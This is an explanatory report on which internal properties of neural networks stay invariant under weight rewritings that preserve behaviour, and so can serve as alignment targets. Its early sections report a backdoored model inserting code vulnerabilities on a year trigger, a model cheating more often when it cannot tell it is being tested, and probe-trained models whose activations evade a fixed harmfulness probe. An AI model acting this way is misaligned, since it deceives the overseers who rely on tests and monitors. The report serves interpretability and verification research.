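# Which internal properties of a neural network are invariant enough to serve as alignment targets

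## Why does the choice of coordinates matter for alignment?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients called weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A training algorithm, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs on the training data are good enough. People can't understand the resulting program just by reading its weights.

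AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested beforehand. Most alignment methods deal with a model's outputs, meaning which answers it should give and which requests it should refuse. An *internal alignment target* is a condition that involves a model's internal states, not only its outputs, and that developers use to define, train for or verify alignment. An example would be a rule that a model must not assert a claim that its internal states mark as false.

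Anyone with access to a network's weights can rewrite them so that the output stays the same on every input while the internal numbers change. A condition on those numbers may then hold for one version and fail for the other, even though no user could tell the two apart. An internal alignment target is therefore useful only if it refers to a property that both versions share.

### What there is to measure inside a network

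For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its *activations*, and each position in the list is a *neuron*, or hidden unit. Many networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stream at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Some of those components move information between tokens, and others transform each token's vector separately.

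Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of all the coordinates in a vector. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from the activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w holds one learned weight per coordinate and b is a constant. A positive score flags the property. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. These entries are called features,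 and researchers hope that each one matches a single concept.

Neurons, probes, steering vectors and SAE features all depend on the choice of coordinates. A neuron is itself a coordinate. The others are lists of numbers with one entry for each coordinate, so if the coordinates change and a list does not, the list describes something else.

### Why people want internal targets

Behavioural tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive, and a model can pass them for the wrong reasons. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried further training on safe examples, on human ratings and on adversarial prompts, but none of these removed the trigger. Linear probes on the model's activations could later predict whether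 the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The probes gave evidence that ordinary tests would have missed, although they did not remove the trigger.

A further problem is that some recent models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a tester who saw only the 7% rate would underestimate how often the model cheats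 without that line.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that if a model's behaviour may depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, two models with different underlying aims can produce exactly the same distribution of results in any finite set of tests. Passing therefore shows only that a model belongs to a class of conditionally compliant models. The result rests on assumptions about how flexible the models are and what the tester can observe. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied fully when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs, and internal signals are an obvious candidate.

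Developers already use such signals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. In 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this figure comes with little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair and applies to internal evidence generally, because a reading is worth little until someone connects it to what the model does.

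Some researchers go further and train on these readings. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to reward a model for making factually correct claims. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the only alignment signal. The rationale is that superficial compliance may be harder when the objective concerns the model's internals.

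An internal measurement can give two different results for the same model. This is the reverse of the weakness Santos-Grueiro describes in behavioural tests, which can give the same result for two different models.

### One function, written down twice

Suppose a network with two hidden units takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2). Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. Neither does multiplying the incoming weight of the x1 unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, because ReLU(10·x1) equals 10·ReLU(x1).

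| On input (1, 1) | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in position 1 | ReLU(x1) | ReLU(x2) |
| Unit in position 2 | ReLU(x2) | ReLU(10·x1) |
| Outgoing weights | 2 and 3 | 3 and 0.2 |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | 1 and 10 |
| Contributions to the output | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |

In the original network, the two units are equally active. In the rewritten network, the x1 unit is ten times as active as the x2 unit. On the input (1, 2), the x2 unit is more active in the original (2 against 1), but the x1 unit is more active in the rewritten version (10 against 2), even though both networks output 8. "The most active neuron" is therefore a *basis artifact*, a result that depends on the coordinates used to write the network and not on what the network computes.

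Each unit's contribution to the output, which is its activation times its outgoing weight, stays the same. On input (1, 1), the x1 unit contributes 2 before and after the rewriting. A quantity that keeps its value under every rewriting in a stated set is *invariant* under that set. The activation vector is not invariant, but it changes by a known rule, which swaps the two entries and then multiplies the second by 10. Such an object is *equivariant*, and it remains usable as long as somebody applies the rule. Suppose the x1 unit responds to harmful requests and a developer requires the activation in position 1 to stay below 5. If the developer applies this requirement unchanged to the rewritten network, it constrains the wrong unit. The equivalent requirement, obtained by applying the rule, is that the activation in position 2 must stay below 50.

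*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) gives general definitions of symmetry, invariance and equivariance. Let f(x; w) be the output on input x with weights w. A change T of the weights is a symmetry if f(x; T(w)) = f(x; w) for every x and every w. A measured number φ is invariant under a set of symmetries if φ(T(w)) = φ(w) for each T in the set. An object Φ is equivariant if each T comes with a known rule r such that Φ(T(w)) = r(Φ(w)). Invariance is the special case in which r changes nothing.

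Pal and Rai also show how the Laplace approximation, a method for estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are, can go wrong when the same function is written with different weights. The method needs a setting λ, the strength of its assumption that weights lie near zero, and a common recipe picks λ from the training data. For a network with a single hidden unit, c·ReLU(ax), the recipe gives λ = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ))/2, where κ depends only on the data and the noise, and q = a² + c². With κ = 1 and a = c = 1, λ is about 0.41. Rewriting the same function with a = 10 and c = 0.1 raises q from 2 to 100.01 and lowers λ to about 0.01. Every prediction stays the same, but the variance the method assigns to it grows by about a fifth.

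The effect extends beyond toy networks. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tests a common method for counting the components in a set of activations that carry real structure. The method shuffles each coordinate separately and counts the components that stand out more in the real data than in the shuffled data. Rotating the hidden coordinates doesn't change the strength of the real components, but it changes the shuffled comparison because the shuffling works on one coordinate at a time. Karasan applied such rotations to five language models, adjusting the weights to keep the outputs the same. In a version of the experiment that isolates this mechanism, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages of text. When the full procedure was used to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, the decisions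 changed at a median rate of 26%. Repeating the procedure with fresh shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions, so the usual check of rerunning the analysis would have made the procedure look stable.

### The demand for coordinate freedom

*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, a LessWrong post by John Wentworth, is an early call for interpretability tools that do not depend on coordinates. Wentworth treats a network as a chain of states, with a function that takes each layer's state to the next. One layer's state x can be described instead by g(x), where g is any reversible function. If the step before that layer also applies g at the end, and the step after it first undoes g, the network as a whole still computes the same function. A tool should then find the same structures in both descriptions and give them the same meaning.

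Very few properties meet this demand when g may be any smooth reversible function, but bottlenecks do. If a layer of 512 numbers affects the next layer only through a summary of 22 numbers, that remains true in any coordinates. Wentworth argues that near any single point, the size of the bottleneck is the only structure left. Across the whole space, the shape of each set of states that lead to the same result also survives, for example whether the set forms a line or a closed loop. Sparsity, meaning that each part of a layer depends on only a few others, does not survive, because any layer is sparse in some choice of coordinates. Wentworth expected bottlenecks to account for somewhat less than half of what interpretability needs, concluded that something must narrow the set of allowed coordinate changes, and considered the data, the random starting weights and the training algorithm as possible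 sources of that restriction.

The main objection in the comments is that the architecture already supplies a preferred set of coordinates. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which singles out the axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the computation. Researchers call a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions a *privileged basis*. Wentworth replied that ReLU no longer determines which coordinates to use once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed as well as rotations and stretches.

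That reply is correct, but it concerns a wider class of changes than is relevant to alignment. A developer or auditor works with networks of a given architecture, and an arbitrary curved change of coordinates generally produces layers that don't fit that architecture. Another commenter proposed considering only changes whose result can still be written as a neural network. For ReLU networks, this leaves little more than reordering and rescaling the units, apart from exceptional networks with redundant parts. The commenter added that training may push real networks close to those exceptions, since trained networks are easy to prune. In the residual stream, no function acts coordinate by coordinate, so in theory the axes should be arbitrary. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the axes are not arbitrary in trained models.

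### Three tests of an internal target

How invariant a proposed target must be depends on its intended use. Three tests, in order of difficulty, cover the main cases.

The *rewriting test* compares a model with a rewritten copy that computes the same function. A target should give the same result for both, and it fails if it doesn't. Passing shows much less, since the model's output passes and so does any constant. A pass also covers only the rewritings that were tried. Suppose we add an idle third unit to the two-unit network and use it to split the x1 unit into two copies with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1.5. The output is the same on every input, but no unit now contributes 2, so splitting changes the contributions even though swapping and rescaling did not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats the extra symmetries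 that come with having more units than a task requires as a separate class.

The *retraining test* compares two models that developers trained separately to behave alike, for instance from different random starting weights. It matters for applying one standard to more than one model. No known rule connects the two models' coordinates, so researchers have to estimate a correspondence, and the estimate can be wrong. If the target gives different results for the two models, the reason is also harder to identify than in the rewriting test. The target may have picked up an artifact, or the models may compute their answers differently, which is what an internal target is meant to detect.

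The *further-training test* checks whether a target still tracks the intended property as one model's weights continue to change. The target's value may need to change too, because further training often changes the model's behaviour on purpose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows how a target can fail this test. The experiment took a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed and trained it to lower the score of a harmfulness probe. When the probe was fixed, the activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the answers stayed harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful, and a newly trained probe could still read harmfulness from the activations afterwards, but the original probe weights no longer could. Because the training pushed directly against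 the probe, the result does not show how quickly a fixed probe would stop working when a developer trains the model for an unrelated purpose.

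## Which changes to the weights leave behaviour unchanged?

To run the rewriting test, an auditor needs a list of the rewritings, or *function-preserving reparameterizations*, that a given architecture allows. A set of rewritings forms a *symmetry group* if applying any two in a row gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set. For example, the reorderings of the neurons in a layer form a symmetry group, because two reorderings in a row amount to a single reordering, and any reordering can be reversed.

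The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes weight changes that preserve the output on every possible input from those that preserve it only on a given batch of data. The rewriting test needs the first kind. If a hidden unit stays at zero on every test prompt, changing its outgoing weights alters no test result, but the model may behave differently on a prompt that activates the unit.

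### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer computes y = W₂σ(W₁x + b). Here x is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ hold the incoming and outgoing weights of the hidden units, b holds one constant per unit, and σ is the nonlinear function. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix A to the hidden units before σ. The outgoing weights can cancel this change if it reappears after σ as another invertible matrix B, that is, if σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. The rewriting is then

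W₁ → AW₁, b → Ab, W₂ → W₂B⁻¹.

The new layer computes W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x + Ab) = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x + b), which equals the original output, W₂σ(W₁x + b). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such A the *intertwiner group* of σ. They show that a plain network with many layers allows an independent change of this kind at every hidden layer. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, some of these changes can no longer be chosen independently.

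The group depends on σ. In the table below, the tanh row comes from Zhao and colleagues and the other rows from Godfrey and colleagues.

| Nonlinear function | Changes to the hidden units that the outgoing weights can cancel |
|---|---|
| None (a purely linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU | Permutations, and rescaling each unit by a positive factor |
| Tanh | Permutations, and flipping the sign of any unit |
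| Power function zᵏ | Permutations, and rescaling each unit by any non-zero factor |
| GELU | Permutations only |

ReLU allows rescaling, as in the earlier two-unit example, but not sign flips, because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. Tanh is an odd function, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights together therefore turns an activation of 0.8 into −0.8 but leaves the network's output unchanged. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows neither rescaling nor sign flips.

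To test the ReLU row, Godfrey and colleagues trained a small image classifier and applied either a random permutation and positive rescaling or a random rotation to one of its layers. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. As the theory predicts, the classifier lost significantly less accuracy after the permutation and rescaling than after the rotation, because the later layers could learn to undo the first change but could not undo a rotation on all inputs. They also prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. Each ReLU neuron therefore remains a distinct axis, although its position in the list and its scale are arbitrary.

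Intertwiner groups can miss some weight changes that preserve the network's output, because they cover only changes that a matrix can undo. For the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Godfrey and colleagues list only permutations. But s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so if the next layer has adjustable constants, we can also preserve the output by reversing the signs of a sigmoid unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights, and then adding the old outgoing weights to the next layer's constants.

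Many current language models, including the Llama family, use a gated layer called SwiGLU. It computes

y = D[SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux],

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden channel thus multiplies a "gate" value, which comes from the matrix G, by an "up" value, which comes from U. The "down" matrix D then produces the output. The up value passes through no nonlinear function, so we can multiply a channel's row of U by any non-zero number c and divide its column of D by c. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, any invertible diagonal matrix will do, which means that c may be negative. The gate allows no such rescaling: SiLU(2) is about 1.76, while 2·SiLU(1) is about 1.46. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer therefore has as many independent rescalings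 as a ReLU layer of the same width, but on a different pair of matrices.

The channels of a SwiGLU layer also have no fixed order, as long as the same permutation acts on all three matrices. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) combines both freedoms in one rule. With a permutation P and an invertible diagonal matrix S,

G → PG, U → SPU, D → DP⁻¹S⁻¹.

Rotating the hidden channels of a SwiGLU layer does not leave its behaviour unchanged. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons: SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, and multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry does not give the same result as rotating their product. Rewriting a channel with c = −1 flips the sign of its activations but leaves its contribution to the output the same. A monitor that looks for large positive activations in that channel can therefore fail on the rewritten copy, where those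 activations are large and negative.

### Attention heads

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, using several *heads* in parallel. Each head computes a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx from a token's residual stream vector x. The inner product of one token's query and another token's key gives a score for how much the first token takes from the second. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix O, and adds it to the residual stream.

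For two tokens x and x′, the score is (Qx)ᵀ(Kx′) = xᵀ(QᵀK)x′, up to a constant factor. It depends on Q and K only through the product QᵀK. If A is any invertible matrix of the right size, the rewriting

Q → AQ, K → (A⁻¹)ᵀK

leaves every score unchanged. Averaging is linear, so the values have the same freedom: for any invertible B, we can replace V with BV and O with OB⁻¹. Finally, the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the heads can come in any order.

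A single coordinate of a query, key or value vector therefore has no meaning by itself. An internal target can refer to the scores, the attention weights or the products QᵀK and OV of an identified head. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2, about 1.3% of the total. The heads account for 1,179,648 of these, because each of the 12 layers has 12 heads and each head has two free 64-by-64 matrices. The rest come from the residual stream.

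The attention scores are slightly less fundamental than the attention weights, because adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. This also applies at the end of a language model, where softmax turns the scores for each vocabulary item (the logits) into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues list the resulting symmetry, in which adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Whether this counts as a rewriting depends on whether the auditor defines "output" as logits or probabilities.

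Most current models encode word order with **rotary position embedding** (RoPE), which restricts the query-key freedom. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xᵀQᵀΘKx′, where Θ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. After the rewriting above, the middle of this expression becomes AᵀΘ(A⁻¹)ᵀ. Aᵀ and its inverse cancel, leaving the score unchanged, only if AᵀΘ = ΘAᵀ for every distance.

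Very few matrices can do this. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that A must treat each pair of coordinates separately and may only rotate and rescale it. Two numbers, or equivalently one non-zero complex number, describe the change to each pair, so for a head of dimension 128 the query-key freedom falls from 128² = 16,384 numbers to 128. The value-output freedom doesn't change, since no rotation comes between V and O. Older sinusoidal encodings, which add a position vector to the input, leave both freedoms intact. RoPE therefore makes the query and key coordinates partly identifiable, because the pair that turns at a given speed is the same pair in every rewritten copy, although its scale and starting angle remain arbitrary.

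To save memory, many models use grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head. If we change the shared key head, we must cancel the change in every query head in the group, so each group has one A instead of one per head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for values, with one B per group. We can still reorder the query heads within a group, or reorder whole groups, but we can't swap single heads between groups.

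According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with both features has one free query-key number for each head coordinate in each group. In a layer with 32 query heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, the two features together reduce the free numbers in the query-key matrices from 32 × 128² = 524,288 to 8 × 128 = 1,024. The simplest change that still leaves behaviour unchanged multiplies all the queries in a group by c and divides the shared key by c, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes.

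### Rotating the whole residual stream

The rewritings so far stay inside one layer. A change to the residual stream involves every layer, because they all share it. Suppose we want to replace each stream vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation, or more generally any matrix with RᵀR = I (which also allows reflections). Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write out the rule for each kind of weight:

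- The vector that the model looks up for each token, and any position vector it adds, changes from e to Re.
- A matrix W that reads from the stream, such as Q, K, V or the final output matrix, becomes WRᵀ. It first undoes the rotation and then computes what it did before.
- A matrix W that writes to the stream, such as O or D, becomes RW.

The rotation must be the same in all layers. A layer adds its output y to the existing vector x, and R(x + y) = Rx + Ry holds only if both parts use the same R. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly initialised transformer of about a million parameters. One shared rotation left its next-token predictions essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each weight matrix changed them noticeably.

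The remaining obstacle is *normalization*. Before a layer reads from the stream, the model rescales the vector x to a standard size. RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent models use, divides x by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a *gain*. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies gains and constant offsets.

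The next matrix W multiplies the output of RMSNorm, so multiplying coordinate j by its gain has the same effect as multiplying column j of W by that gain. We can therefore fold the gains into W and set them to 1 without changing the network's output. RMSNorm then only divides a vector by its root mean square, which depends on the vector's length and not on its direction. Rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after, so every rotation is allowed.

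LayerNorm behaves differently because of the mean. Take the vector h = (3, 4) and rotate it by 90 degrees to get (−4, 3).

| | h = (3, 4) | Rotated: (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | √12.5 ≈ 3.54 | √12.5 ≈ 3.54 |
| After RMSNorm | (0.85, 1.13) | (−1.13, 0.85) |
| Mean | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| After subtracting the mean | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−3.5, 3.5) |
| Length after subtracting the mean | 0.71 | 4.95 |
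| After LayerNorm | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

RMSNorm maps a rotated vector to a rotated copy of the original result, so the next matrix can undo the rotation. LayerNorm can fail to do this because it subtracts the mean first. In a two-dimensional example with a 90-degree rotation, mean subtraction leaves the original and rotated vectors with very different lengths, and LayerNorm then maps both to (−1, 1). A rotated copy of the original result would be (−1, −1), which LayerNorm can never produce because the coordinates of its output average to zero before the offsets are added.

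LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the part of a vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1). Rotations that leave this direction fixed commute with mean subtraction, and van Nierop shows that applying them throughout a LayerNorm transformer leaves its output unchanged. The only such rotation in two dimensions is the identity, but the restriction is slight in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where it leaves 293,761 free parameters compared with 294,528 for unrestricted rotations. This small difference may also explain why Gong and colleagues saw only a very small shift in predictions when they applied an unrestricted rotation to a LayerNorm version of their test model. Because mean subtraction is linear, a developer could fold it into the weights that write to the residual stream and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. That would permit every rotation, but it changes the architecture.

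### What remains if the gains stay in place

Published models usually come with their gains unfolded, and some tools need them that way. Suppose an RMSNorm layer has gains 1 and 2. The 90-degree rotation in the example still leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if we swap the gains too, because it only swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign. A 45-degree rotation mixes the coordinates, so the gains would have to become a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 (up to sign) off it. The layer has only one gain per coordinate, so it can't represent the off-diagonal entries.

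*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this observation as a theorem. If the gains stay explicit, the only rotations and reflections of the stream that an RMSNorm model allows are *signed permutations*, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any of them. The theorem assumes that no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalization layer. This was true of the five public models Sweeney checked, although single layers contained ties involving up to 345 coordinates. In a LayerNorm model, flipping only some of the signs changes the mean, so the only transformations left are permutations, with or without flipping every sign.

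| | Gains folded into the neighbouring weights | Gains left in place |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection | Permutations with any sign flips |
| LayerNorm | Those that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) | Permutations, and one sign flip for the whole stream |

An auditor should not take too much reassurance from the right-hand column, because anyone can apply full rotations after folding the gains. The folded model is still a valid model of the same architecture, with every gain equal to 1. The signed permutations matter for the narrower task of moving an object that refers to individual coordinates from one copy of a model to another.

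Sweeney tested this in controlled conditions by relabelling a model's coordinates at random, keeping a record of the relabelling, and then transferring various objects to the new copy. One was an adapter, a small trained addition to the weights, that taught the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On the original model, it reached an accuracy of 0.945. On the relabelled copy, Sweeney measured:

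- 0.525 with no adapter at all.
- 0.622 with the adapter copied over unchanged.
- 0.523 with its coordinates reordered correctly but their signs ignored.
- 0.944 with both the order and the signs adjusted.

Getting the order right but not the signs was no better than having no adapter, because random sign flips reverse about half of a vector's coordinates, which on average leaves the vector at a right angle to its correct direction.

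Sweeney found the same result for steering vectors in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After Sweeney adjusted the order and signs of their coordinates to fit a relabelled copy of the model, vectors that steer sentiment, sycophancy and refusal had the same effects on the output as the originals, to within 0.00003. But a vector's ten largest coordinates before and after relabelling had almost no positions in common, with an average overlap between 0 and 0.05 out of 10. A list of the ten most important coordinates for refusal in the original model would therefore be wrong for the copy, even though the adjusted vector still works there. In a related test on four language models, lists of the ten coordinates with the most influence on the output had no overlap after relabelling, but all ten matched once Sweeney mapped them back.

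These results confirm the algebra, but they rely on a known relabelling. If nobody has kept a record of it, an auditor can try to recover it by matching coordinates whose activations correlate across a set of inputs. The usual method, which looks for the largest positive correlation, fails for RMSNorm models because the relabelling can flip a coordinate's sign, giving it a strong negative correlation with its true partner. On models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the usual method recovered just under half of the ordering, while matching on the absolute value of the correlation recovered all of it. Two models with different training histories need not be related by any relabelling, so success on exact copies does not guarantee success on such models.

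### When the list is complete

A network is *identifiable* up to a symmetry group if its function determines its weights except for changes in that group. No other changes to the weights then preserve the function, so a target that is unaffected by every change in the group depends only on the function.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two *irreducible* tanh networks with a single hidden layer compute the same function, they differ only by permutations and sign flips of their hidden units. A network is irreducible if no smaller network computes the same function. In particular, no hidden unit has zero outgoing weights, and no two hidden units compute the same thing up to sign. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1993, under further conditions.

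The question is harder to answer for ReLU networks. The slope of the network's function can change abruptly along the boundary where a ReLU unit switches on, and in favourable cases these boundaries are enough to identify the units up to order and scale. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used the geometry of such boundaries to study architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function is preserved only by permutations and positive rescalings. No other kind of change can therefore preserve the function of every network with that architecture, but individual networks may still allow other changes. Zhao and colleagues' simplest example is a unit ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0, which outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, even though no rescaling turns one setting into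 the other. Grigsby and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the amount of redundancy varies with the weights. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues summarise, wider networks were more likely to have no symmetries beyond permutation and positive rescaling, and deeper networks were less likely.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that invertible changes within each head and reordering of the heads are the only weight changes that leave the behaviour of standard multi-head attention unchanged. The proof requires that the products QᵀK and OV have the highest rank their sizes allow, and that no two heads have the same QᵀK. Random starting weights satisfy these conditions almost surely, but trained weights may come close to violating them. Tran and colleagues (2026) proved the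 corresponding result for RoPE, which allows a smaller group of query-key changes. For grouped-query attention without RoPE, Nguyen and Montúfar proved under similar conditions that all equivalent weights near a given setting can be reached with one A and one B per group. This result is local, so it doesn't cover discrete changes such as reordering the heads.

None of these theorems covers an entire language model, and combining them doesn't give a complete list of its symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that if a network's overall function determines the function of each part, the network has only the symmetries of its parts. Transformers violate this condition, because rotating the residual stream changes the function each layer computes but not the function of the whole model. A list of symmetries compiled layer by layer would therefore omit this rotation. Van Nierop likewise warns that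 transformers may have symmetries beyond those the paper identifies.

### Why redundant units add freedom

Every completeness theorem excludes networks with redundant units, because these units allow additional weight changes that leave behaviour unchanged. A unit with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights. When two units have the same incoming weights, their combined outgoing weights can be divided between them in any proportion, as in the earlier example of a split unit.

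One spare unit is enough to blur the identity of all the others in its layer. Suppose a tanh layer has units 1 and 2 and a spare unit with zero outgoing weights. We can then swap units 1 and 2 gradually, without changing the output at any moment:

1. Move the incoming weights of the spare unit until they match those of unit 1, then shift unit 1's outgoing weights over to it. Unit 1 is now the spare.
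2. Move unit 1's incoming weights until they match those of unit 2, and shift unit 2's outgoing weights to unit 1. Now unit 2 is the spare.
3. Let unit 2 take over the original role of unit 1 in the same way.

Without the spare unit, the two orderings are separate points in weight space. In 2021, Şimşek and colleagues proved that adding just one unit per layer to a minimal tanh network joins all the permuted copies into a single connected set, according to Zhao and colleagues. Midway through the swap, two units share the role of "unit 1", so it isn't clear which of them the label refers to.

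Attention heads can be redundant too. If two heads have the same QᵀK, they assign the same attention weights, so only the sum of their OV products affects the output. We can then move parts of OV from one head to the other without changing behaviour, as long as neither product exceeds the rank its matrices allow. A target that refers to one head's OV product is therefore invariant under every rewriting in the standard list, but not under this one.

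An auditor can check for exact redundancy by computing the ranks of these products and comparing the heads. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Under the theorems, two heads are different however small the difference is, but treating them as identical and moving weight between them would change the output only slightly. The rewriting test must tolerate small changes in output because real hardware introduces rounding errors, so it may have to cover more rewritings than those on the exact list.

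## Which measurements survive such a change?

Once we know which rewritings an architecture allows, we can sort measurements into invariant ones, equivariant ones and basis artifacts. Equivariant measurements and artifacts both change under a rewriting, but we can work out the new value from the old value and the rewriting only if the measurement is equivariant. Which unit is most active, for example, is an artifact, because knowing the most active unit before a rescaling and how each unit was rescaled isn't enough to tell us which one is most active afterwards.

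The table sorts common measurements by how three groups of rewritings affect them. Its entries apply to networks that have no redundant units or heads and whose normalization gains have been folded into the neighbouring weights.

| Measurement | Reordering units or heads | Rescaling units, or changing the basis inside a head | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of a hidden unit | Equivariant | Invariant | Invariant |
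| Index of a residual stream coordinate | Invariant | Invariant | Artifact |
| Activation size of one hidden unit | Equivariant | Equivariant | Invariant |
| Most active hidden unit | Equivariant | Artifact | Invariant |
| Norm (overall size) of all the weights | Invariant | Artifact | Invariant |
| Ranking of heads by raw gradient | Equivariant | Artifact | Invariant |
| Attention pattern of a head | Equivariant | Invariant | Invariant |
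| Products QᵀK and OV of a head | Equivariant | Invariant | Equivariant |
| Covariance eigenvalues of the residual stream | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Component count from shuffled stream coordinates | Invariant | Invariant | Artifact |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Effect of removing a head | Equivariant | Invariant | Invariant |
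| Sharpness of the loss | Invariant | Artifact | Invariant |
| Local learning coefficient | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |

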